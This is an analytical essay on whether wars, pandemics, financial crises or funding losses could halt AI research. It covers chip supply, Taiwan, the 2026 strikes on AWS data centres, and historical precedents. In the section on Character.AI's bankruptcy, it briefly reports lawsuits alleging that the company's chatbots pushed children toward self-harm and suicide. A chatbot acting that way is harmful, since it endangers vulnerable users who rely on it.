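A few very large companies pay for most AI research. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it on data centres, and rent computing capacity to other developers. According to 钛媒体, OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, including $10.6 billion paid to Microsoft for rented computing. Its revenue that year was $13.1 billion, so its research depended on investors.

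Anthropic is in a stronger position. It has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). It raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). But it has also committed to spending about $800 billion on compute, roughly six times its cash.

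Some companies that supply AI laboratories with computing capacity also fund them. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so a laboratory could lose both funding and computing capacity if one of these companies ran into trouble.

Losing a funder could slow AI research, but it would not destroy knowledge. Money is also, in principle, the easiest to replace of the things AI research depends on. OpenAI's research budget for 2025 was about a tenth of what the US government spends on research and development each year, and a government that considered AI vital could pay it. Commitments of $800 billion would be much harder to replace.

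### Progress on a fixed stock of chips

Suppose that the factories stopped making AI chips but every existing chip kept working. Progress would then depend on better algorithms, which let developers reach the same capability with less computing. Ho and colleagues model a system's capability as

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *F* is the number of operations used in training, *k* is how much capability rises with ln *F*, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. They estimate *k* at 0.168 and find that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. A year of better algorithms was therefore worth as much as multiplying training compute by exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

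Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Gains that don't depend on new hardware add a further sixfold, for a combined 30-fold increase each year. Without new hardware, only the sixfold increase would remain. Because capability rises with the logarithm of the combined increase, progress would be 47% slower (ln 6 is 1.79, and ln 30 is 3.40).

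The answer depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of threefold a year, and the safety report gives a range of two to six. When Ho and colleagues look only at the models with the best algorithms, they get ninefold. The table keeps the growth of compute at fivefold:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Slowdown if hardware growth stops (%) | Time needed for one year's former progress (years) |
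|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 70 | 3.3 |
| 3-fold | 59 | 2.5 |
| 6-fold | 47 | 1.9 |
| 9-fold | 42 | 1.7 |

Ho and colleagues also estimate directly that capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year on fixed training compute, compared with 0.55 at the frontier. That is a slowdown of 45%, but their range of 0.1 to 0.5 units means it could be anywhere from 9% to 82%. Most of the uncertainty comes from *k*, which they could estimate only from three families of Meta's Llama models.

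DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2025, fits the general picture. In Epoch AI's data, it took about a fifth as much training compute as GPT-4 had in 2023, but scored 146 on the group's index, compared with 126 for GPT-4. Some of that improvement may come from distillation (training on another model's outputs), in which case the compute figure omits part of what produced it.

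A halt in chip production wouldn't freeze training runs at once, because companies could take chips away from customers or train for longer. The computing a dollar buys grows only about 1.3 times a year, so most of the fivefold growth must have come from using more chips or using them for longer.

### Why better algorithms need chips

The example assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without new chips, but researchers need compute to test their ideas. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and his figures for Claude suggest that a leading model doesn't need an enormous final training run. But he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Laboratories use it for the many experiments that come before the final run, as well as for the run itself.

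Cotra uses a simple model in which researchers' labour, *L*, and compute for experiments, *E*, matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(*L* × *E*)

OpenAI's accounts fit this model reasonably well. The model implies that an efficient company would spend half its budget on each input, and rented computing made up 55% of OpenAI's research costs. The comparison is rough because the computing costs include final training runs as well as experiments.

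If half of the chips disappeared and labour stayed the same, the rate would fall by 29%, and the yearly gain from algorithms would fall from sixfold to about 3.6-fold. If AI agents running on the same chips did nearly all the labour, *L* would halve too, and the gain would fall to about 2.4-fold. In both cases research would slow considerably but continue.

The sixfold rate would also be hard to sustain on a fixed stock of chips. Each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, and laboratories have kept up the pace by adding people and compute. More efficient AI agents might partly compensate by doing more research on the same chips.

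Some past improvements may also have depended on growing scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a technique that improves efficiency by 1.1 times in a small training run but fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. Ho and colleagues assume that a technique gives the same gain at every scale. Davidson expects differences across scales to matter little when a company measures its progress every few months. They could matter more for an estimate that covers several years of rapidly growing compute, so sixfold may be too high for a world without new chips.

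Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies limit research on new capabilities to 15% of their compute from January 2027. They estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, by about a year. The estimate gives a rough idea of what a deep cut in research compute would do, though a shock that destroyed chips could also take away the computing that companies use to serve customers and earn revenue.

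## Could a war halt AI research?

War has already damaged some of the equipment that AI runs on. In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran attacked data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud computing company. The attacks were a small test of the fifth premise, that a shock could hit AI's concentrated resources hard enough, and soon enough, to stop progress, and a war over Taiwan would be a much bigger test.

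### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, separate data centres that can take over from one another after a fire or a power cut. 404 Media reported that on 1 March, objects struck one of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire. AWS soon confirmed that drones had hit two of its UAE facilities and that another had damaged a facility in Bahrain by landing near it. According to The Stack, this was apparently the first physical attack on a data centre of one of the biggest cloud companies.

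Two of the three UAE zones went offline. Standard backup plans relied on the other zones in the region, so they failed when several went down together (Christian 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). Banks and payment companies had outages, as did Careem, a ride-hailing and food-delivery service. Some customers could not legally restore their systems abroad because national rules required their data to stay in the country.

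Later attacks made recovery harder. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again in late March, according to The National (2026), and in April a second zone there failed and the whole region went offline. AWS expected repairs to take several months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*). On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027 (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*).

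Most customers recovered much sooner than the buildings did. They had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach, according to an AWS statement quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Customers whose only copy was in a data center AWS could not restore lost their data permanently.

### What the strikes did to AI development

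There is no public sign that the strikes delayed a leading AI model. The services that failed mostly supported ordinary business software, and most of the world's AI computing was in the United States. Amazon still planned to invest $220 billion in 2026, mostly in new infrastructure.

The strikes did show that AI can make a data centre a military target. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the US military ran some of its work on AWS, including intelligence tasks that used Anthropic's Claude. Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain attack was deliberate and gave military use as the reason. Nobody has disclosed whether the strikes affected any military computing. Analysts Kahn cites expect more such attacks, partly because data centres are large, visible and dependent on exposed cooling equipment.

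The war also changed plans for the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, one of the largest AI projects outside the United States. In April Iran's armed forces warned that the campus's first phase, Stargate UAE, was a potential target. Officials will probably spread the rest of the planned 5 gigawatts across several sites, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). They are also considering air defences and underground buildings. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is progressing as planned.

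Construction of the first phase continued during the war. Nagraj (2026) reports in *UAE–US AI Campus* that by December builders had finished two buildings that will supply the phase's first 200 megawatts. That is enough for roughly 100,000 advanced chips if each needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. The war seems to have had more effect on where the UAE will build than on whether it will, although the new design could still add costs or delays.

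The fighting also affected chipmakers' supplies. Qatar's helium production shut down after reported drone strikes, according to Tom's Hardware, and the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix relies on that helium to cool silicon wafers. Yet the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC still expected its 2026 revenue to grow by about 44%, according to *台积电法说会*, 张's account of the company's October earnings call. The forecast suggests that any shortage did not seriously hold TSMC back. The company had time to find other supplies, and ships could still reach Taiwan.

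### Why Taiwan's chip plants could stop undamaged

A blockade could stop fuel shipments to Taiwan, which imports nearly all its fuel. Natural gas generates more than 40% of Taiwan's electricity, and in recent years the island has stored less than two weeks' supply. The government could reserve power for chip plants for a while, but it would also have to supply hospitals, water pumps and the armed forces.

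Chip plants also need a constant flow of pure gases and chemicals. Making an advanced chip takes more than 1,000 steps, according to TrendForce (2025), and one bad input can ruin wafers at many stages. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) reports that impure gas, caused by a fault at a supplier, forced TSMC to scrap wafers worth millions of dollars at its Arizona plant in 2025. The plant's quarterly profit fell from $140 million to $1.4 million, though the fault may not have been the only cause.

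The machines also need spare parts, software and specialists from abroad. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would make its plants inoperable because they depended on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States. If China captured the plants intact, those countries could refuse to supply or repair the machines. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could disable its lithography machines in Taiwan remotely.

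Staff might be even harder to replace. About 87% of TSMC's more than 83,000 employees work in Taiwan, according to Patel and his co-authors. In a war some would flee, some would join the armed forces and others might refuse to work for an occupier. Much of their skill is tacit, so new staff could not learn the work from the plants' manuals alone.

A short blockade would do much less harm if it ended before equipment deteriorated or staff left. Companies could use the chips they had and catch up on orders later. A blockade lasting a year or more would slow AI research substantially. On the earlier estimate, progress would fall to roughly half its former rate if the world's stock of AI chips stopped growing.

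That estimate assumes existing chips keep working. While training Llama 3 in 2024, Meta recorded roughly 200 failures of chips or their memory in 54 days on a system of 16,384 chips. At that rate, without repairs, the system would lose about 8% of its chips a year and have a little over three quarters left after three years. The actual loss would probably be smaller, since engineers can fix some faults and take parts from broken machines.

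### How quickly other plants could replace Taiwan's

Chipmakers name each generation of chips in nanometres, and newer generations have smaller numbers. TSMC's first Arizona plant makes 4-nanometre chips, a generation that includes Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors. The plant was increasing production and earning a profit by July 2026, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026).

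Other advanced plants outside Taiwan are at different stages:

| Country | Position in late 2026 | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| United States | TSMC makes 4-nanometre chips in Arizona, and Intel makes its own advanced chips there | TSMC's second Arizona plant should start making 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Japan | TSMC's first plant makes older kinds of chip | Its second should start making 3-nanometre chips in 2028 |
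| South Korea | Samsung makes advanced processors as well as memory chips | Samsung is also building an advanced plant in Texas |

Despite this progress, over 90% of TSMC's capacity was still in Taiwan in late 2025, according to Patel and his co-authors. The company plans to build 13 more advanced manufacturing and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years. It has raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion, but its chief executive, C.C. Wei, declined to give a firm timetable, Focus Taiwan (2026) reports. Wei has said that about 30% of TSMC's capacity for chips of 2 nanometres and below will eventually be in Arizona, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*. Even then, losing Taiwan would mean losing most of TSMC's capacity for these chips.

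TrendForce reports that constructing a chip plant in the United States now takes 18 months to two years, down from about three years for the first Arizona plant. Installing equipment and testing the production line can add another year or more. A plant started after a blockade might therefore produce chips in about three years if everything went well.

The faster schedule would be hard to meet in a war, because it relies on help from Taiwan and because other companies would be competing for the same machines. In 2025, AI processors made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins them to their memory. Patel and his co-authors say that restoring advanced chipmaking from zero would take decades. That seems too pessimistic for the world as a whole, because the plants in Arizona and South Korea would provide trained staff and working examples. Starting production at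 one plant in three years is plausible, but replacing most of Taiwan's output would probably take much longer.

### How likely is a war over Taiwan?

American assessments of the near-term danger of a war over Taiwan became more reassuring during 2026. In late 2025 the Pentagon said that China was preparing to be able to win such a war by 2027, according to Taipei Times (2026). In March 2026 US intelligence agencies judged that Chinese leaders did not plan to invade that year and had no fixed timetable for unification. They also said that Chinese officials saw a high risk of failure, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026).

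By October US officials considered a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 increasingly unlikely. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) gives two main reasons. An anti-corruption campaign has delayed China's military preparations and left only two active members, including Xi Jinping, on a military commission that once had seven. China's leaders also want to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election produces a friendlier government. The officials thought the danger could increase if the governing Democratic Progressive Party won again.

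These judgements come from anonymous officials, and Xi could change his mind. Evidence about military readiness is firmer than evidence about his intentions. Michael DeSombre, a senior US diplomat, said publicly that investors were overestimating the risk of conflict by 2027, according to Taipei Times' *Strait war risk exaggerated* (2026). He had a diplomatic reason to sound calm. The assessments also focus more on invasion than on a blockade, which would need fewer troops and could begin with ship inspections.

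If the danger does rise after the 2028 election, TSMC's second plants in Arizona and Japan may be operating by then. They would offset some of the lost chip production but could not replace Taiwan's output.

### How war can increase research

The Second World War destroyed laboratories and scattered scientists, but it also brought American research far more money. According to the economic historians David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg, federal research spending, adjusted for inflation, rose about sixteenfold between 1940 and 1945. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, a wartime agency, signed more than 2,200 contracts with universities and companies for work on radar, penicillin and many other projects. The contracts were worth about $536 million, or roughly $10 billion today.

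In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), the economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat linked the agency's contracts to patents and compared local clusters, each made up of one technology in one county. Clusters that had received more wartime support patented more after the war, and the difference lasted until at least the 1970s. Those places also gained more high-technology companies and jobs. American invention as a whole shifted towards the technologies the agency had funded.

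The agency chose capable contractors, so its money may have gone to places that would have done well anyway. Gross and Sampat reduce this problem by checking that the clusters were developing similarly before the war. Their comparison is less informative about the national total because a successful cluster could attract inventors from elsewhere.

Some of the gains came directly from relocation. In 1940 British scientists took the cavity magnetron, a powerful new radar component, to the United States because Britain lacked the capacity to develop and manufacture it while under attack. Within months the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had a radar laboratory, which eventually employed nearly 4,000 people. MIT became the largest contractor of the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD).

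The war hurt other parts of American science. Vannevar Bush, who ran the agency, estimated in *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945) that it had deprived the country of about 150,000 science and technology graduates. Researchers also had to put aside work with no military use. The government imposed secrecy on more than 11,000 patent applications, and Gross found in separate research that the secrecy reduced and delayed later inventions based on them. German universities, already weakened by the dismissals of the 1930s, did not share in the American boom.

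A war could bring AI more public money too, but money is less scarce in AI now than it was in American science in 1940. Amazon's planned investment for 2026 alone is more than 20 times what the OSRD spent, adjusted for inflation. If Taiwan's chip plants stopped, extra money would mostly raise the price of existing chips. A government could still speed up some research by taking chips from consumer services. It would probably favour military projects and restrict publication, so researchers elsewhere might learn less from the results.

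### General nuclear war

A general nuclear war is the only kind of war that could destroy people, equipment and institutions almost everywhere leading AI research is done. The United States and Russia have nearly 90% of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. Attacks on major cities, power systems and ports would kill many researchers and stop most data centres, including some far from any explosion. A nuclear explosion high above the Earth can also damage electrical equipment over a wide area. In 1962 an American test above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away.

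Famine after a nuclear war might kill more people than the explosions. Burning cities could send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight and reduce harvests for years. In *Nature Food* in 2022, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated that more than five billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, and more than two billion after a war between India and Pakistan. Such a regional war would leave nearly all the leading AI laboratories standing, but their countries might have little food or electricity to spare for research.

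The amount of soot a nuclear war would produce is highly uncertain. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a nuclear war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cause severe global cooling. The cooling depends on how much material burns and how high the smoke rises, which nobody can test directly at full scale. A nuclear war between the United States and Russia would be a catastrophe for AI research even if the lower soot estimates were right.

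Knowledge of AI would probably survive, because textbooks, code and open model weights are stored in many countries, including some in the southern hemisphere that might escape direct attack. Chipmaking would be much harder to recover because it depends on thousands of specialised suppliers. Survivors would also have more urgent uses for electricity and engineers. AI research could stop for decades, but it would end permanently only if industrial society never recovered or later generations chose not to resume it.

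### Slowing, moving or ending AI research

A regional war like the one in 2026 would probably delay individual projects and lead companies to build elsewhere. It would slow AI as a whole only if it reached a large share of the world's chips, or cut off an essential material for longer than stocks lasted.

A long war over Taiwan would slow AI worldwide for several years and move chipmaking to other countries. China could also take the lead in research, since it has its own chip industry and would depend less on TSMC than the United States would. If the United States has 75 units of AI computing and China has 15, and the American total stops growing, China would catch up in 12 years by adding 5 units a year, or in about two and a third years by doubling its total annually.

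The longer period seems more realistic, since China's chipmakers cannot buy the most advanced machines and would face tighter sanctions. The United States would also keep some production in Arizona. This would change if China won quickly and Taiwan's staff and foreign suppliers were still willing to cooperate, but such cooperation seems unlikely.

A conventional war that damaged data centres in both the United States and China would be worse, because it would remove chips already in use. Research could still continue at surviving sites or in other countries, as wartime radar research did, although those countries would need chips. Only a general nuclear war, or a conventional war that destroyed industry on a similar scale, would probably stop AI research almost everywhere at once.

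## Could a pandemic or a financial crisis halt AI research?

A pandemic or a financial crisis would leave the world's chips and data centres intact, but a pandemic would keep people from working, and a financial crisis would cut the money for staff, electricity and new machines. Researchers have measured how COVID-19, the 1918 influenza and the Great Depression affected science and invention, and each hurt some kinds of work much more than others.

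### Scientists during COVID-19

Myers, Tham and colleagues surveyed the leaders of research groups in April 2020, when many laboratories had closed (*Unequal effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientists*, 2020). Women, "bench" scientists (who work with physical samples and equipment) and especially parents of young children reported large losses of research time. Scientists with young children at home had a 17% greater reduction in hours, according to Northwestern University (2020).

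Some of the same researchers ran a second survey in January 2021, with 6,982 respondents in the United States and Europe. Gao, Yin and colleagues (2021) compared the two surveys in *Loss of New Ideas* and found that scientists had been working 7.1 hours a week less than normal in April 2020 but only 2.2 hours less by the following January. The roughly two-thirds of respondents who did no research on COVID-19 published 9% fewer papers in 2020 than in 2019, submitted 15% fewer and started 36% fewer new projects. Scientists normally began about three projects a year, so each lost roughly one on average.

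Early in the pandemic, bench scientists lost more working hours than people who could work at a desk. But the number of new projects fell by about the same amount in nearly every field. Gao and colleagues suspect that exhaustion and the lack of face-to-face meetings caused this decline. Fields that need only computers therefore seem to have had an advantage in continuing existing projects but not in starting new ones. Gao and colleagues also examined 9.49 million articles and preprints and found that, outside COVID-19 research, the share of co-author pairs working together for the first time fell by about 5%.

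The project figures come from scientists' own reports, and scientists in different fields may mean different things by a "new project". Some of the missing projects were probably only delayed.

### City closures in 1918

The influenza of 1918 killed roughly 0.6% of Americans, many of them young adults. Cities closed schools, churches and theatres to slow it, some for much longer than others. *Lockdowns and Innovation* (Berkes, Deschênes and colleagues, 2023) used these differences to test whether keeping people apart harms invention. The 50 large cities it studied accounted for 39% of US patent filings, according to Adhikari's summary of the research, also titled *Lockdowns and innovation*. Cities with longer closures had no greater fall in patenting during the pandemic, and they patented more afterwards. Closures may have protected inventors' health or local businesses well enough to make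 up for the lost contact.

That result measures the effect of the closures, not of the disease itself. The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office's *U.S. Patent Activity* (2008) records that patent applications nationwide fell 15% in 1918, then rose 34% in 1919 to a higher number than in any earlier year. The First World War was also taking inventors away from their work in 1918, so the figures can't show how much of the fall came from influenza. The closures of 1918 were also milder than those of 2020, because most offices and workshops stayed open.

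### AI and chips from 2020 to 2022

COVID-19 did not obviously interrupt AI research. OpenAI published GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, in May 2020. That November, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them.

Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, are a slightly better guide to the pandemic's effect than a list of successes. They rose from about 6,700 in 2019 to 9,500 in 2020, but much of that work must have been under way before the pandemic. They then slipped to 9,100 in 2021, after growing by around 40% in each of the previous two years, and rose to 10,400 in 2022. A drop in the number of projects started in 2020 could explain the dip in 2021. But this is only one conference, and authors could send their papers elsewhere.

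Chip production grew throughout the pandemic. Worldwide chip sales rose about 7% in 2020 and 26% in 2021. ASML delivered 26 EUV lithography machines in 2019, 31 in 2020 and 42 in 2021, even though its engineers often couldn't travel and had to guide local staff through repairs remotely. The chip shortage of those years came largely from a change in demand. Carmakers cancelled orders in the spring of 2020, and when they wanted chips again, the makers of laptops and other electronics had taken the capacity. Most of the missing chips were older, cheaper kinds that aren't used to train leading AI models.

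Even strict lockdowns rarely stopped chip plants. Yangtze Memory kept its Wuhan plant running through the city's lockdown in early 2020. The worst disruption in Taiwan came in June 2021, when an outbreak among migrant workers at the chip-testing company King Yuan Electronics closed its plants for two days. The company expected to lose about a third of that month's output.

COVID-19 was a fairly mild test of the industry. It killed about 0.2% of the world's population in its first two years, mostly older people, and Taiwan kept the virus almost entirely out until 2021.

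### How severe a pandemic would have to be

Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If each person worked six 12-hour shifts a week instead, 2.3 people would be enough. A power station or data centre could then fill every post with 44% of its staff away, at least until the remaining staff were exhausted.

This assumes that any worker can do any job, which is far from true in a chip plant. Suppose a plant depends on 20 teams of five specialists, and has to stop if any team has fewer than two people at work. If each person's absence is independent of the others', the chance that the plant has to stop at a given moment rises steeply with the absence rate:

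| Staff absent (%) | Chance that the plant must stop (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 13 |
| 30 | 46 |
| 40 | 84 |
| 50 | 98 |

The staffing numbers are invented, and the real risk could be higher because colleagues infect one another. Employers can reduce that risk by keeping crews apart. In spring 2020, New York's grid operator had some of its control-room staff live on site for weeks.

For most employers, absences during COVID-19 stayed far below the dangerous levels in the table. In January 2022, when US infections peaked, illness kept about 2% of American workers off the job. When the US government prepared for a severe influenza pandemic in 2006, it assumed that as many as 40% of workers might stay away in the worst weeks, because they were ill, caring for relatives or afraid.

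A few weeks with 40% of workers absent would probably close some chip plants, but the chips already in data centres would keep working as long as they had power. AI researchers can work from home, and AI agents could take over some of their sick colleagues' work. A pandemic would probably have to keep around half of essential power and data-centre staff away for months to stop electricity and data centres in several countries at once. This is a rough judgement because nobody has seen a modern power grid under such conditions.

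A disease much deadlier than COVID-19 or the 1918 influenza could halt AI research by killing workers or frightening them into staying at home. If it killed as large a share of people as the Black Death did, the damage could continue after the infections ended. Power grids and chip plants need constant maintenance, as Egypt's canals did, and too few trained people might be left to do it.

### The credit collapse of the 1930s

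AI research could lose its funding if investors lost faith in AI or if credit collapsed across the economy. A general credit collapse would be an outside shock, but a loss of faith would be a judgement on the field itself, as in the "AI winters" of the 1970s and 1980s, when funders tired of disappointing results.

The Great Depression is the best-documented example. US output fell by 26%, and almost a third of the country's banks suspended business. Mitchener and Richardson, in *Bank Lending and Deposit Crunches during the Great Depression*, attribute about a third of the fall in bank lending between 1929 and 1932 to surviving banks that cut back when depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and less than half as much to bank failures.

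US patent applications fell by 37%, from 89,752 in 1929 to 56,558 in 1933. They hardly changed in the year after the stock market crash of October 1929, then fell by 11% in 1931 and about 16% in each of the next two years, as banking panics spread. Applications didn't pass their 1929 level again until 1965.

Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti (2022), in *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation*, found that the decline came entirely from independent inventors:

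| Patents by | 1920s | 1930s | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent inventors | 227,000 | 133,000 | −41 |
| Companies | 156,000 | 172,000 | +10 |
| Both | 383,000 | 305,000 | −20 |

Independent inventors used their own savings or found wealthy backers nearby, much as start-ups do today, and rarely borrowed from banks. The Depression ruined or frightened many of those backers, but established companies could pay for research out of their earnings.

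To test whether money was the cause, Babina and colleagues compared counties where at least one bank had suspended business between 1930 and 1933 with counties where none had. Independent inventors' patents fell 13% further in the counties with suspensions, and the gap lasted for 70 years. The drop was largest among young and inexperienced inventors, and the missing patents were mostly of lower quality. Patents by large established companies rose in the same counties. Patents by new companies fell 3.4% further there than elsewhere, according to Kellogg Insight's *What Happens to Innovation During an Economic Crisis?* (2022).

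Among inventors who patented both before and during the Depression, those in the distressed counties were more likely to move to a company. Research described by the Hoover Institution found that inventors who had been active in the Cleveland area in the 1920s went on patenting at about the same rate as earlier inventors there. If other places were similar, much of the national decline came from people who never started patenting.

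A single bank suspension is a crude test of distress, since 71% of counties met it and they were somewhat larger than the rest. Comparing counties also can't measure the total national loss. But the fall in independent patenting was more closely linked to measures of local wealth and capital than to unemployment or retail sales, which supports the view that inventors mainly lacked funding.

Bank distress also harmed invention at companies with their own research laboratories, mostly in industries that needed a lot of outside capital, according to a 2014 study by the economists Ramana Nanda and Tom Nicholas. The overall damage was limited because many research companies were in places with less bank distress or in industries that needed less capital. AI now needs more capital than almost any other kind of research, so this finding is less reassuring than the rise in company patents.

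### Were the 1930s an inventive decade?

The economic historian Alexander Field thinks the 1930s were the most inventive decade of the century. His paper *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003) uses total factor productivity, the measure that Broadberry and Zhai used for Song China. John Kendrick, who compiled the data, had found that it grew by 2.0% a year from 1919 to 1929 but only 1.6% from 1929 to 1937. Field objects that 1937 is a bad year to stop, because 14.3% of workers were still unemployed, compared with 3.2% in 1929, and productivity tends to look low in a half-recovered economy. Using 1941 instead, he gets 2.27% a year from the same data. Rearmament had begun by then, but the government had spent only 2.5% of its military total for 1941–45.

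Companies also hired more researchers during the Depression. Field (2026), in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*, reports that jobs in research and development rose from 6,274 in 1927 to 10,918 in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940. One of the new researchers, Wallace Carothers, invented nylon after DuPont recruited him from Harvard. Field also credits the spread of electric motors in factories and the construction of highways, bridges and dams.

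Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, reject Field's ranking. Kendrick's data missed much of the improvement in workers' education, so some of what looked like technical progress came from schooling. Their corrected figure for technical progress in 1929–41 is 1.86% a year, below the 1.98% of 1948–60 and the 2.21% of 1960–73. They seem to be right about the ranking. But 1.86% is well above their average of 1.3% for 1899–1941, so the Depression didn't halt technical progress.

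Patents could fall while productivity rose because they measure different stages of innovation. A patent application records a new idea, while productivity rises when companies put ideas to use, often many years later. Factories that installed electric motors in the 1930s were finishing a change that had mostly happened in the 1920s. The fall in patents also came from independent inventors, while company laboratories were growing.

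Any shortage of new ideas in the 1930s evidently didn't slow later growth much, since productivity grew even faster after the war. The government's wartime research spending may have made up for part of the loss, though.

### How AI companies pay for research

The large technology companies are in a similar position to the established companies of the 1930s, and AI start-ups are closer to the independent inventors. Microsoft made a profit of about $102 billion in the year to June 2025. Google and Meta can also pay for AI research with money from their other businesses, mainly advertising.

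But AI spending has grown so fast that even their profits may not cover it. Amazon's operations brought in about $140 billion in cash in 2025, and the company planned to invest $220 billion in 2026. Unless that cash grew by more than half, Amazon would need to borrow or use its savings.

Other companies had already started borrowing heavily. In October 2025 Meta arranged about $27 billion of financing for a data-centre campus in Louisiana. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80% of the project, which raised most of the money by selling bonds. Developers without large profits sell shares instead. Anthropic, for example, filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. A credit collapse could quickly close that route. The economist Jay Ritter counted 159 initial public offerings by American companies in 2007 and 21 in 2008.

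In December 2025 the Bank of England cited estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half of the money coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. It warned that lenders as well as shareholders would then lose money if AI companies' values fell. Two months earlier, the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, thought the AI boom could end like the dot-com boom of the 1990s but was unlikely to cause a wider financial crisis, because it relied less on debt. That argument becomes weaker as AI companies borrow more. More borrowing also means that a loss of faith in AI could itself set off a general credit collapse, so the two kinds of financial crisis might not stay separate.

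Google is probably the best placed of the leading developers to keep going. It has a profitable business, its own AI chips and its own data centres, and its revenue grew by about 9% in 2009, during the global financial crisis. Some Chinese developers would have support too. Alibaba and Tencent earn profits from other businesses, and the government could order state banks to lend.

Anthropic has $131 billion in cash and $800 billion of computing commitments. Assuming the commitments fall due evenly over ten years, the cash would cover about 20 months of them without any revenue. Its suppliers might accept smaller payments, because otherwise they would have chips and no one to rent them.

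OpenAI looked more exposed because it spent more on research in 2025 than it earned in revenue. Unless its finances have improved a great deal since then, it would have to cut research sharply or find a rescuer if investors stopped funding it.

A credit collapse would be more likely to slow AI research than to halt it, mainly by reducing purchases of new chips. In the model by Ho and colleagues, progress would slow by 27% if training compute grew twofold a year instead of fivefold. The slowdown would be larger if laboratories also had to cut their experiments.

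### What happens when a developer fails

Character.AI, whose users chat with AI versions of real and invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It filed amid investigations by state and foreign regulators and lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had pushed children to self-harm and suicide, not because of a credit collapse. The company put its assets and its debts at between $50 million and $100 million each, according to court filings reported in AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026).

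Character.ai's court notice, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), offered the assets free of earlier claims, so a buyer could take over the service without its debts. According to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the brand, website, apps and AI models with a bid of more than $32 million, and plans to keep the service running. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part of the bid at $24.7 million and the number of user accounts at 21 million. The court still has to approve the sale at a hearing due on 7 and 8 December.

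Disney won a separate part of the auction with a $20 million bid for some of the company's legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of its intellectual property. Character.AI could offer rights to two buyers because both can use the same software and designs at once, unlike machines.

The company's co-founder, Noam Shazeer, had left for Google in a $2.7 billion deal in 2024, and the two winning bids of 2026 total only about 2% of that. The lawsuits and two years of better models from competitors must explain part of the difference. But it also suggests that an AI company can lose much of its value when a few people leave.

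Model weights should easily survive a bankruptcy because they are cheap to store. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Storing it costs about $46 a month at a typical cloud price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte. The greater danger is that a buyer locks the weights away, or that nobody left at the company knows how to use them.

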